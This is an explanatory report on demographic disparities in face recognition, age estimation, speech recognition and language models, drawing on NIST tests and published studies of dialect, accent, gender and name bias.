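Birthplace is an imperfect proxy for race. In 2019, NIST limited its analysis by birthplace to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, so that birthplace would be a reasonable guide to ancestry. Results for people born in West Africa may still not apply to Black Americans, whose ancestry is more mixed. Cameras and lighting can also differ between countries. But these problems cannot explain all the differences in false match rates, because the rates also varied by race in NIST's US mugshots, which are labeled by race.

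The tests also provide little information about poor photos. According to the Federation, an algorithm that missed about 1 in 500 true matches between mugshots missed about 1 in 30 when it compared kiosk photos with visa photos. Grother's slides show that false matches can also become more common when a face is turned away from the camera or the image is very small. The effect on the gap between groups is harder to predict because, according to NIST, poor photos may widen it for some algorithms and narrow it for others.

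Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, gave the Federation a much lower estimate, saying that error rates for different racial groups differ in practice by a factor of about 1.5. Klare was also chief executive of the vendor Rank One in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*.

This estimate may conflict with NIST's results less than it seems to. NIST's ratio of 23 compares people from distant parts of the world, while a vendor's estimate may refer to racial groups within one country, a different threshold or only its own product. But Klare gave the figure in conversation, without published data, and has a commercial interest. NIST's ratios are stronger evidence about one-to-one matching of good photos because NIST tested every algorithm in the same way and published the results. Neither figure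 can replace a test of the system a buyer plans to use, on the people and photos it will be used with.

### Whether the gaps have narrowed

Overall accuracy has improved. At a false match rate of 0.003%, the best algorithm in January 2025 missed 0.13% of true matches, about a third of the best rate in 2020. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall false match rate, so improvements appear as fewer misses. A customer who installs a better algorithm can use some of the improvement to set a stricter threshold, which reduces false matches for every group. If the customer keeps the old target for false matches, most of the benefit goes to people the system would otherwise have failed to recognise.

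The ratios between groups have no common trend across companies. The Federation took the 20 most accurate algorithms, which came from 12 companies, and tracked the same three ratios as before for the eight companies that had submitted at least four versions: West Africans to Eastern Europeans, women to men, and older to younger people. All three ratios tended to fall over time for Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One. Disparities increased for SenseTime, and the other four companies had mixed results.

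This analysis correlated the date of each version with the size of each ratio. These correlations are unreliable with only four versions, because if there were no real trend, chance would still produce a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, about half the time.

Companies' own accounts suggest some improvement. Idemia announced in 2022 that its algorithm had nearly identical false match rates across groups, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms in latest NIST*. The company also described the algorithm as more than twice as fair as its 20 most accurate competitors. Klare told the Federation that NIST's tests had helped his company identify and reduce differences between racial groups. NIST agrees that some developers have addressed the problem since 2019. The mixed record across companies suggests that developers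 can narrow the gaps, but that improving overall accuracy does not automatically do so.

### Age checks

Facial age estimation is a separate product that estimates a person's age from a single photo. A shop or website can use it to keep out people who are too young, but a cut-off at the legal age would let through many teenagers who look slightly older than they are, so operators often add a buffer. With an age limit of 18 and a buffer of seven years, only people whose estimated age is at least 25 pass automatically, and everyone else must prove their age another way.

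A buffer can affect groups differently. Suppose, for example, that the software's age estimates are off by an average of 3.5 years in either direction and the errors follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 years. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out for one group, while the estimates for another group have the same spread but are two years too high on average.

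| | Estimates right on average | Estimates two years too high |
|---|---|---|
| 17-year-old passes, cut-off at 18 | 41% | 59% |
| 17-year-old passes, cut-off at 25 | 3% | 9% |
| 27-year-old has to prove age, cut-off at 18 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 27-year-old has to prove age, cut-off at 25 | 32% | 18% |

The buffer greatly reduces the number of 17-year-olds who pass in both groups, but the ratio between the groups rises from 1.4 to 2.5. It also shifts the burden onto young adults, who have to prove their age more often in the group with accurate estimates, because the error that lets more children through in the other group also lets more adults through.

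NIST measures both sides of this trade-off. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) counts a false positive when the software estimates that someone aged 14 to 17 is over 25. It also reports a stricter version, in which someone aged 14 to 20 is estimated to be 28 or older. A false negative occurs when someone who is old enough does not pass.

In the results from May 2026, the lowest false positive rate with the cut-off at 25 was 1.7%, for an algorithm from Dermalog, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. An algorithm from Onfido had false negative rates of 6.0% for females and 12.8% for males, respectively the lowest and second-lowest so far. Men fared worse than women on this measure, whereas false matches in face recognition are usually more common for women. The software may have judged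 women's ages more accurately, or it may have tended to overestimate them, in which case more underage girls would probably pass as well. False positive rates for each sex are needed to tell which explanation is right.

Errors also varied by region. The latest Innovatrics algorithm had low average errors for men from East Asia, Eastern Europe and South East Asia, but its average error for East African men and women had only just fallen below 3.5 years, the level at which NIST marks a result in yellow. Cognitec's new algorithm also had a lower error for East African women than before. Disparities were falling among the newest algorithms. No algorithm is best for every purpose, however. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the*, reported in September that the rankings changed with demographics, image resolution and the age threshold. A shop that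 chooses an algorithm by its overall rank may therefore get one that performs poorly for the shop's customers and age buffer.

### Tasks beyond identification

Many products analyse pictures of people without identifying them or estimating their age. They may find a face in a photo, separate a person from the background or answer questions about what someone is doing. Sony's research division, Sony AI, released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025 to test software on these tasks and on face matching. It contains 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The people in the photos consented, were paid, and reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age, so testers do not have to guess these from appearance.

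The detailed labels can help researchers explain a gap as well as measure it. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and Sony's researchers linked this to the greater variation in those people's hairstyles. A developer could respond by adding photos with more varied hair, which might help more than simply adding photos of women.

The benchmark also revealed stereotyping in models that describe pictures in words. When asked neutral questions about people's occupations, a model sometimes described them as sex workers, drug dealers or thieves, more often for some pronoun and ancestry groups than for others. The model added information it had not been given, as the translator did when it assumed that a nurse in a Turkish sentence was a woman.

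FHIBE is too small to replace NIST's tests of rare false matches. If its 1,981 people were divided evenly into 50 groups, each group would have about 40 members and 780 possible pairs of different people. A test of that size would probably record no false matches for a group whose true false match rate was 1 in 15,000.

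## Benchmark tests of speech recognition

Researchers test speech recognition by running it on recordings already transcribed by hand and calculating the word error rate. Such tests have repeatedly found more errors for Black Americans than for white Americans, and more for people with second-language accents than for speakers of mainstream American English. Results comparing women and men conflict.

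### How a recogniser turns sound into words

A recogniser first cuts a recording into short slices and measures the energy in each slice at different pitches. An acoustic model, trained on recorded speech, estimates which sounds or letters the slices contain. A language model, trained on text, estimates how likely each sequence of words is. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, give a common rule for combining the two:

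score = log(acoustic probability) + α × log(language probability)

The software outputs the sequence of words with the highest score. The weight α is a setting that developers tune in advance.

A dialect can cause errors in either the acoustic model or the language model. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Mojarad and Tang (2026) explain in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* that AAE speakers often shorten a group of consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes'". They can also leave out "is" or "are" wherever mainstream American English would allow a contraction, as in "she happy". An acoustic model trained on few AAE speakers may not recognize "tes'" as "test". A language model trained on standard written English will assign a low probability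 to "she happy", however clearly the person said it.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) quotes a Black speaker who said "he a pastor". Suppose the acoustic model gives this wording a probability of 60% and "he's a pastor" 40%, while the language model gives the second wording ten times the probability of the first. If α, the weight on the language model, is 0.5, the standard wording scores about twice as high, and the software changes what the speaker said. If α is 0.1, the speaker's wording scores slightly higher. A weight that gives the fewest errors on average can therefore be too high for people whose grammar is rare in the training text.

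Many newer recognisers use one network for both jobs, so they may have no separate weight to adjust. But the network still learns from its training transcripts which words usually follow one another.

The same sentence, "He a pastor", shows how the word error rate treats dialect. If the software writes "he's a pastor", it has substituted one of the three words, and the rate is 33%. If it writes "he passed her", it has substituted two, and the rate is 67%. The second transcript loses the meaning completely while the first keeps it, but its error rate is only twice as high.

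### Five commercial systems in 2020

In the best-known comparison, Koenecke and colleagues used interviews with 73 Black speakers from North Carolina, New York State and Washington, DC, and 42 white speakers from California. They matched 2,141 excerpts from each group by speaker age, speaker sex and excerpt length, then ran them through products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's product had the fewest errors (27% and 15%) and Apple's had the most (45% and 23%).

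The difference was larger for transcripts bad enough to be useless. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of the excerpts from Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers.

These results are historical, because the companies have updated their products many times. One weakness of the study is that its Black and white speakers lived on opposite sides of the country, but Koenecke and colleagues had some evidence that dialect mattered more than region. A linguist counted AAE features in 150 excerpts, and excerpts with more of them had more errors. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used the fewest AAE features, and their median error rate of 20% was close to the 18% of white speakers in Sacramento.

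To find out which part of the software was responsible, the researchers identified 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same sex and similar age had both said. Averaged over the five products, the error rate on these phrases was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Because the words were identical, differences in grammar or vocabulary could not explain this gap, so the researchers concluded that it came mainly from the acoustic models. They also tested three public language models, which predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better overall than the white speakers', although they predicted "he a pastor" much less well than "he's a pastor".

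### Pronunciation and grammar

The matched phrases show that pronunciation matters, but they cannot rule out an effect of grammar because they exclude every sentence that only AAE speakers would say. The relative gap was roughly two to one on both matched phrases and full excerpts, but the absolute gap was smaller on matched phrases, at 10 percentage points instead of 16. Grammar could account for some of that 6-point difference, or short, common phrases may be easier for everyone.

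Mojarad and Tang tested how two AAE features, a missing "is" or "are" and shortened consonant groups, affect speech recognition. They ran 10,036 stretches of speech from 223 speakers through five openly available recognisers and compared stretches with and without these features. A missing "is" or "are" raised the error rate of the whole stretch more than a shortened consonant group did. Shortened consonant groups mostly caused errors in the word that contained them. When both features occurred together, their effects added up, with no clear extra effect from the combination. Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

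This study probably underestimates the effect of pronunciation. Mojarad and Tang used software to label which consonants were shortened, and it agreed with one human annotator on 64% of words and with the other on 41%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 60%. Random labelling mistakes make a real effect look smaller. Shortened consonants are also only one of many ways AAE pronunciation differs, so the result does not contradict Koenecke and colleagues. Pronunciation and grammar both seem to contribute to recognition errors, and a developer who collects more AAE recordings would need to keep the speakers' own grammar in the transcripts.

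### The Pacific Northwest study

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, so that regional differences in speech would not be mistaken for racial or ethnic ones. Four people came from each of four groups: African American, Caucasian American, ChicanX (Mexican American) and Yakama (a Native American people of Washington State). Each read a list of words in the phrase "write ___ today". The researchers used every product's default settings for US English, as a typical customer would. The tests took place in 2022, so the results do not describe the companies' current products.

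| Group | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 24% | 9% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Caucasian American | 14% | 7% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| ChicanX | 24% | 13% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 24% | 12% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

Scott and colleagues write that white speakers had the lowest error rates on all four systems, but their own figures show Black and white speakers tied on IBM's. IBM's system had by far the widest gap for ChicanX speakers, yet a buyer who checked only for a gap between Black and white speakers would have judged it the fairest.

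The product also mattered more than the speaker's group. Amazon's error rate for its worst-served group (13%) was lower than Apple's for its best-served group (14%). But each group had four people, so one unusual voice could move an average by several points.

The researchers' counts give little support to their claim that much of the bias comes from differences in vowels, such as whether a speaker pronounces "cot" and "caught" the same way. Apple's product made 1,854 errors on the African American speakers' recordings, and at most 13 of them coincided with any of the three pronunciation features for which the study reports counts.

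Word lists are also easier than conversation. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori and colleagues tested four recognisers on conversations between nurses and patients at home. Amazon's general product was the most accurate, but its median error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a 2026 review. Its average error rate was 86% for utterances of fewer than five words and 37% for those of more than 11, partly because the software credited correct words to the wrong person. Short answers can carry a lot of medical information, but products from Google and Amazon got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time, according to another review, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*. A doctor reading such a transcript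 may not be able to tell whether the patient said yes or no.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, including Google's Chirp-3 and Meta's Omnilingual, on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the most errors on average. The gap between them shrank significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, which covers accents of the British Isles, the gap grew again with each of the most recent releases, and Omnilingual's was back at the whole period's average of about nine percentage points.

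Newer systems sometimes did far worse than older ones on a minority accent. On one set of short sentences, the error rate for speakers whose first language was Nkore, from Uganda, was 65 percentage points higher with a 2023 Meta model than with an earlier version of OpenAI's Whisper. Meta built its model to cover more than a thousand languages, so the comparison does not show that customers who update a single product should expect such a large drop in accuracy. But a developer could release an update with such a drop without noticing, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations that developers published of these 16 systems on English recordings took any account of accent diversity. All the developers tested mainstream American English, so they would easily have noticed a drop in accuracy there.

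Most of the minority accents in this study belonged to people who had learned English as a second language. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on Black Americans. It tested nine openly available models, five of which use a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, to write the transcript. The researchers suspected that these five would work worse for Black speakers, because large language models learn mostly from standard written English. The test used Fair-Speech, a collection from Meta in which Americans of different ethnic groups read the same prompts aloud. The table shows six of the nine models, and the last three use a large language model.

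| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 times |
| Whisper-small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 | 1.8 times |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 times |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 | 2.4 times |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 times |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 times |

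Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine models, but the large language models did not consistently widen the gap. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a model from 2026, had the largest relative gap between Black and white speakers in the table but also the lowest error rate for Black speakers. Wav2Vec2-large had one of the smallest relative gaps because it worked badly for everyone. Qwen3-ASR would therefore be a better choice for Black users than the models with smaller relative gaps, although its error rate would still be higher for them than for white users.

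Whisper-large-v3 had similar error rates for Black and white speakers, and the difference could be due to chance. But its error rate for Asian speakers was only a third as high (3.3%). All these figures come from people reading prompts, which leaves out the grammatical features that Mojarad and Tang found to matter.

### Women and men

In 2017, the linguist Rachael Tatman found that YouTube's automatic captions were less accurate for women than for men. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) attributes that result to differences in pronunciation and rhythm. A second 2017 study, by Tatman and Conner Kasten, found no reliable difference between the sexes.

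Koenecke and colleagues found the opposite of Tatman's first result. Averaged over the five products, men had more errors than women in both racial groups:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black speakers | 30% | 41% |
| White speakers | 17% | 21% |

One likely reason is that the Black men in the sample used more AAE features per word than the Black women. Earlier research also suggests that men speak less formally in conversation, with more shortened words and false starts. The products made fewer errors on Black women's speech than on Black men's, but still far more than on white men's, so an average for all women would have hidden how poorly the products served Black women.

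The result can also depend on the recordings. Ginjala and colleagues found almost no difference between the sexes on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. On Fair-Speech, the same nine models made 1.3 to 2.4 times as many errors for men as for women. The researchers suggest that Fair-Speech exposes differences in men's and women's voices because everyone reads the same prompts. Another possibility is that the men and women in the collection differ in ethnicity or accent. Ethnicity affected the comparison of first languages in the same data, where the models appeared to do worst for native English speakers because a disproportionate number of them were Black or Native American.

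*Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Saha, Bao and Patwari, 2026) tested two models that write down speech sounds instead of words. It compared each model's error rates for women and men in four collections of recordings and found one significant difference. One model, ZIPA, had an error rate 6.7 points higher for women in WAXAL, a collection of African speech. The other model did worse for men in the same collection, but with only 52 men the difference was not significant. If there were no real differences, eight comparisons would still have about an 8% chance of producing at least one result this strong, so the finding needs repeating. Software generated the test's "correct" sounds from written text, so an accurate record of a non-standard pronunciation would count as an error.

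Gaps can also depend on a speaker's role in the conversation. Kumar and colleagues tested eight models on 162 psychiatric interviews in Kannada, Hindi and Indian English and found differences by sex and between patients and clinicians. The interviews included 110 patients but only seven clinicians, so the results for male and female clinicians are based on very few speakers.

Across these studies, speech recognition performance differs more, and more consistently, by race and accent than by gender. Those differences also affect women in the worse-served groups, but the studies do not support a general claim that speech recognition works worse for women.

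### What pruning does to the gaps

Large recognisers are expensive to run, so developers often prune them by removing parts of the network that seem to contribute little. They usually judge the pruned model by its average error rate. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, tested how pruning affects different groups. They connected the 32-layer listening part of a large Whisper model to a language model, then removed layers two at a time. After each removal, they retrained the small network that connects the two parts. The table shows word error rates on Fair-Speech.

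| Layers removed | Everyone | Black speakers | White speakers | Asian speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 20.6% | 13.7% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 20.1% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 22.7% | 16.3% |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 31.7% | 26.5% |

Removing two layers reduced the computation the model needed and made it slightly more accurate on average, so a developer would have had good reason to adopt the change. But the model made more errors for Black speakers, who already had the most errors. This first step is the least certain part of the study, because the researchers trained each version only once. Chance variation in training could produce changes of less than a point, and their significance test accounts only for chance in the choice of recordings.

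The gaps widened more clearly in the later pruning steps. With eight layers removed, the gap between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points, and the gap between men and women from 3.3 to 11.1 points, with men doing worse. The ratio between Black and white speakers rose from 1.3 to 1.6, while the ratio between Black and Asian speakers fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92, which on its own might suggest that pruning was neutral in relative terms. The conclusion can therefore depend as much on which groups are compared as on whether the gaps are measured in absolute or relative terms.

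The effect varied across models and datasets. In two smaller versions of Whisper, removing just two layers raised the average error rate by 2.3 and 10.8 percentage points, so a developer would have noticed the damage. On Common Voice, speakers with Indian and other South Asian accents had about 1.4 times as many errors as US speakers both before and after pruning, but the absolute gap grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points.

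Kolluri and colleagues also tried to repair the pruned models with a light form of extra training. This training reduced errors for every ethnic group but helped the best-served groups most. In models with ten layers removed, it cut the error rate by 8.0 points for Asian speakers and 3.3 points for Black speakers.

### Text that nobody said

Some recognisers add whole phrases that nobody spoke. An invented phrase can do more harm than a misheard word, because it may read naturally and give the reader no reason to check it.

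*Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and other researchers, examined the text that Whisper invents when it transcribes speech. The recordings included people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to Ginjala and colleagues, about 1% of the transcripts contained invented text, and 38% of those inventions were harmful.

Whisper generates a transcript one piece of a word at a time, using both the audio and the text it has already generated. When the audio provides little information, Whisper relies more on which words usually come next, so it can add words that nobody said. People with aphasia often pause for a long time to find a word, which may put them at greater risk of such errors.

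Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence into recordings from Common Voice. When the silence equaled a quarter of each recording's length, Whisper-small's error rate roughly quadrupled for speakers with African accents but barely changed for Canadians. With more silence, most of this increase in the gap disappeared. The researchers suggest that a short silence can make the model repeat itself in a loop. A single loop can add hundreds of words, so a few recordings could account for much of a small group's average error rate.

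Accent alone can trigger the same fault. On 511 recordings of Indian-accented English without added silence, the small version of Whisper inserted 3.2 words for every 100 spoken, the medium version 1.5 and the large version 9.6. For US accents, the large version inserted about 1 per 100. When one speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", the large version wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Most insertions were less misleading. About 43% were repeated phrases, 48% were small grammatical words, and 9% added new content.

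A customer who upgraded from the medium to the large version would have got fewer errors overall, but the error rate for Indian speakers rose from 13.2% to 19.0%. Newer designs do better, with insertion rates below 3.1% on the same recordings for all five models that include a large language model.

### How a silence limit cuts people off

In the simplest form of endpointing, the software starts a timer whenever the sound level drops and ends the turn if the timer reaches a fixed limit. Any new speech resets the timer.

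Someone who stutters may block, which means they briefly can't produce the next sound. A timer that measures silence can't distinguish a silent block from the end of a sentence. If a person says "set an alarm for", blocks, and then says "six thirty", the assistant may receive only the first four words and start to reply while the person is still trying to speak.

The risk builds up over a sentence. If each gap between words has the same chance p of exceeding the limit, and a request has k gaps, the chance that the assistant cuts the person off is:

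1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of one speaker's gaps and 10% of another's exceed the limit, the assistant cuts off the first speaker in about 6% of requests with six gaps and the second in about 47%. With 12 gaps, the rates are 11% and 72%. These figures are only a rough guide because real blocks do not occur independently at every gap, but they show why short commands may work for someone who cannot dictate a message.

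People who do not stutter also pause in the middle of sentences. In the interviews that Mojarad and Tang used, a woman describing a children's game said "they almost alike", paused for 0.41 seconds and continued, "except you have to be in a line of some sort". A pause limit of 0.4 seconds would have ended her turn after three words.

Benchmarks based on complete recordings don't measure this problem. Koenecke and colleagues, for example, chose excerpts that began and ended at natural pauses, so the software never had to detect when a speaker had finished. Even a test that counted the missing words would understate the harm. In the alarm example, losing two of six words gives an error rate of 33%, but the request fails completely.

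A longer limit would help people who pause, but raising it from 0.5 to 2 seconds would delay every response by 1.5 seconds. A developer who tunes the limit for the average user will therefore tend to keep it short, for the same reason that training on pooled data favours the largest group. The limit can differ between users, however, and Apple has tested adjusted limits with people who stutter.

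## Experiments on language models: dialect, names and gender

Benchmarks use photos or recordings of people who differ in many ways besides the group they belong to. Language models allow a tighter test because they work with text. A researcher can send the same request twice, changing only a cue to the person's group, such as a name, pronoun or dialect, and compare the answers. These paired-prompt experiments have repeatedly found prejudice against people who write in a dialect. The results for names and gender vary much more between models and tasks.

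### Changing one cue at a time

In an experiment published in 2004, two economists sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications. Those with white-sounding names such as Emily got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to ChatGPT for its developer, OpenAI.

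If the rest of the prompt stays the same, only the cue can explain a consistent difference in the answers. But chatbots' answers are partly random, so they can differ even when nothing has changed. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs of one woman and one man, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype, and in another quarter they will get the reverse.

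Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the second rate from the first. If a woman's name leads to the education answer with probability w, and a man's name with probability m, the net rate is:

w(1 − m) − m(1 − w) = w − m

If w is 60% and m is 50%, then 30% of pairs are stereotyped and 20% are reversed, so the net rate is 10%. A pair of screenshots posted online as proof of bias could easily come from a chatbot with a net rate of zero.

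Names are imperfect cues because they can suggest age, race and religion as well as gender. Experiments that only swap names also miss the other differences between groups of users, including how they write and what they ask about.

Dialect captures some of that difference, but, as Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, not all Black Americans speak African American English (AAE), and some people who speak it are not Black. Rewriting a sentence in another dialect can also change its meaning or tone. Researchers can avoid this by using unaltered texts from different people, but those texts then differ in subject as well as dialect.

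### Judging people by their dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, and another 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety. They inserted each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says ___ tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives. The prompts never mentioned race. Results were broadly consistent between the translated pairs and the unrelated tweets.

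The adjectives came from a series of studies that had recorded Americans' stereotypes of ethnic groups since 1933. The researchers tested five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, most of them in several sizes. Overall, the adjectives that the models linked most strongly to AAE were more negative than those people had chosen for African Americans in any of the earlier studies. Several models favoured "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". But when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explicitly about African Americans, the top adjectives were all positive.

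The models also matched writers of AAE with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and writers of standard English with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. A job's link to AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in its prestige.

In two further experiments, the models decided hypothetical criminal cases in which the defendant's tweet was the only evidence.

| Decision | AAE | Standard English | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
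|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% | 6.6 | 1.1 times |
| Death sentence instead of life for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% | 4.9 | 1.2 times |

These gaps show which way dialect shifts a model's decisions when it has no relevant information. They do not predict how many people an AI system would wrongly convict, because no court decides a case on one tweet. The job experiment is closer to real use, because some employers already use software to analyse applicants' social media posts.

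Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text with other kinds of irregularity, and found that a general bias against text that departs from standard English could not adequately explain their results. Individual features of African American English (AAE), such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to trigger the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

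Training with human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model towards better answers, did not remove the prejudice against AAE. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives for African Americans, when the group was named, rose from 0.2 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.0 in GPT-3.5. The adjectives for AAE went from −1.1 to −1.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers write that models trained with human feedback show stronger hidden prejudice, but this comparison found no significant increase. They have better evidence that larger models, which understood AAE better, were also more prejudiced against it. A developer who tested a large model only by naming racial groups could miss this prejudice and conclude that the model had become fairer.

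*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared standard German with seven regional dialects, including Bavarian. Every model tested linked dialect speakers with negative traits and made decisions that reflected those links. Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it text in that dialect, the opposite of the American pattern. This may be because developers have trained models to be careful when a prompt mentions Black Americans, but not when it mentions speakers of German dialects.

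The prejudice probably starts in the training data. AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), partly because the filters developers use to clean the text remove a disproportionate amount of AAE. Later training can add to the problem, because developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score possible answers, and reward models tend to score text in AAE lower.

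### How ChatGPT replies to ten kinds of English

Fleisig and colleagues studied how ChatGPT replies to people who write in different varieties of English. They gave GPT-3.5 about 50 everyday messages in each of ten varieties and counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and the replies. For American English, the replies contained 78% as many of these features as the messages did. The table gives the results for the other nine varieties, and its spelling figures are approximate.

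| Variety | Features kept in replies | Messages with British spelling | Replies with British spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 72% | 45% | 5% |
| Indian | 16% | 59% | 9% |
| Nigerian | 13% | 22% | 1% |
| Kenyan | 10% | 34% | 4% |
| Irish | 4% | 58% | 2% |
| African American | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Scottish | 3% | 67% | 4% |
| Singaporean | 3% | 28% | 6% |
| Jamaican | 2% | 13% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 thus wrote in American English by default, even to people whose spelling showed they used another variety. Nearly all the British features it kept are also grammatical in American English, so British English may be only an apparent exception. GPT-3.5 kept more features of varieties from countries with larger populations, perhaps because its training data included more text from those countries.

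Fleisig and colleagues asked native speakers of each variety to rate the replies on five-point scales. On average, speakers of the eight varieties other than American and British English rated the replies to their variety as 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping, 15% more condescending and 9% worse at understanding the message than American and British English speakers rated theirs. These speakers also rated the replies as 10% more respectful, possibly because some people associate standard English with respect. Of the eight groups, only AAE speakers did not rate the replies as more stereotyping.

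These ratings are weaker evidence than a paired-prompt experiment would provide. The American and British messages were Reddit posts, the Indian and Nigerian ones were personal letters, and the Singaporean ones were text messages. Each group of speakers also rated only its own variety. Differences in subject matter or in how harshly each group rates could therefore explain some of the gap.

Having the chatbot copy the user's dialect, an obvious remedy, made some things worse. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to match the style of each message, ratings for stereotyping rose by 9% and ratings for comprehension fell by 6%. With the same instruction, GPT-4's replies were rated better than GPT-3.5's for comprehension but another 18% higher for stereotyping. One Singaporean called a reply's exaggerated local English "slightly cringeworthy", and an AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea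 of a chatbot using the dialect. The study did not test GPT-4 without this instruction, so it does not show whether GPT-4's default replies were better or worse.

### Dialect in newer models

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six openly available models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek. The study collected more than 17,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and used one of Google's Gemini models to translate them into standard English. It then split each tweet in two and tested whether each model preferred the AAE ending or the standard English one. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Overall, all six tended to prefer standard English even when the tweet had begun in AAE. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" had the strongest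 effect.

A writing tool with this preference would tend to turn its users' words into standard English without being asked. But the test may exaggerate the preference, because people wrote the AAE endings and a language model wrote the standard ones. Language models often assign higher probability to text from other language models than to text by people, whatever the dialect.

The same study asked the models to label each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the label changed between the AAE and standard versions for 15% to 53% of the tweets. To check whether poor translation caused some of these changes, the researchers had Gemini translate the standard versions back into AAE. They kept only the tweets for which both AAE versions received the same label and native speakers judged the new version natural. For Gemma 3, the AAE and standard labels agreed for 84.9%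 of all tweets and 86.6% of those kept, so translation explains little of that model's inconsistency. A changed label could matter to a company that uses such labels to decide which complaints to answer first, though it is not always a worse label.

### What ChatGPT does with a user's name

ChatGPT's memory feature is on by default and stores personal details for later chats. In 2024, the user's name was the detail it stored most often. ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

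Eloundou and colleagues tested whether a user's name changed the models' replies. They took the opening messages of real chats, mostly from paying users, and had six OpenAI models answer each message as if it came from people with different names. GPT-4o, one of the six, then compared the replies without being told which name went with which reply.

The study found no significant differences by gender or race in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality. In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended requests. When users asked for a story, the rate was above 2% for GPT-3.5, the oldest model. Every other model averaged below 1% on every task.

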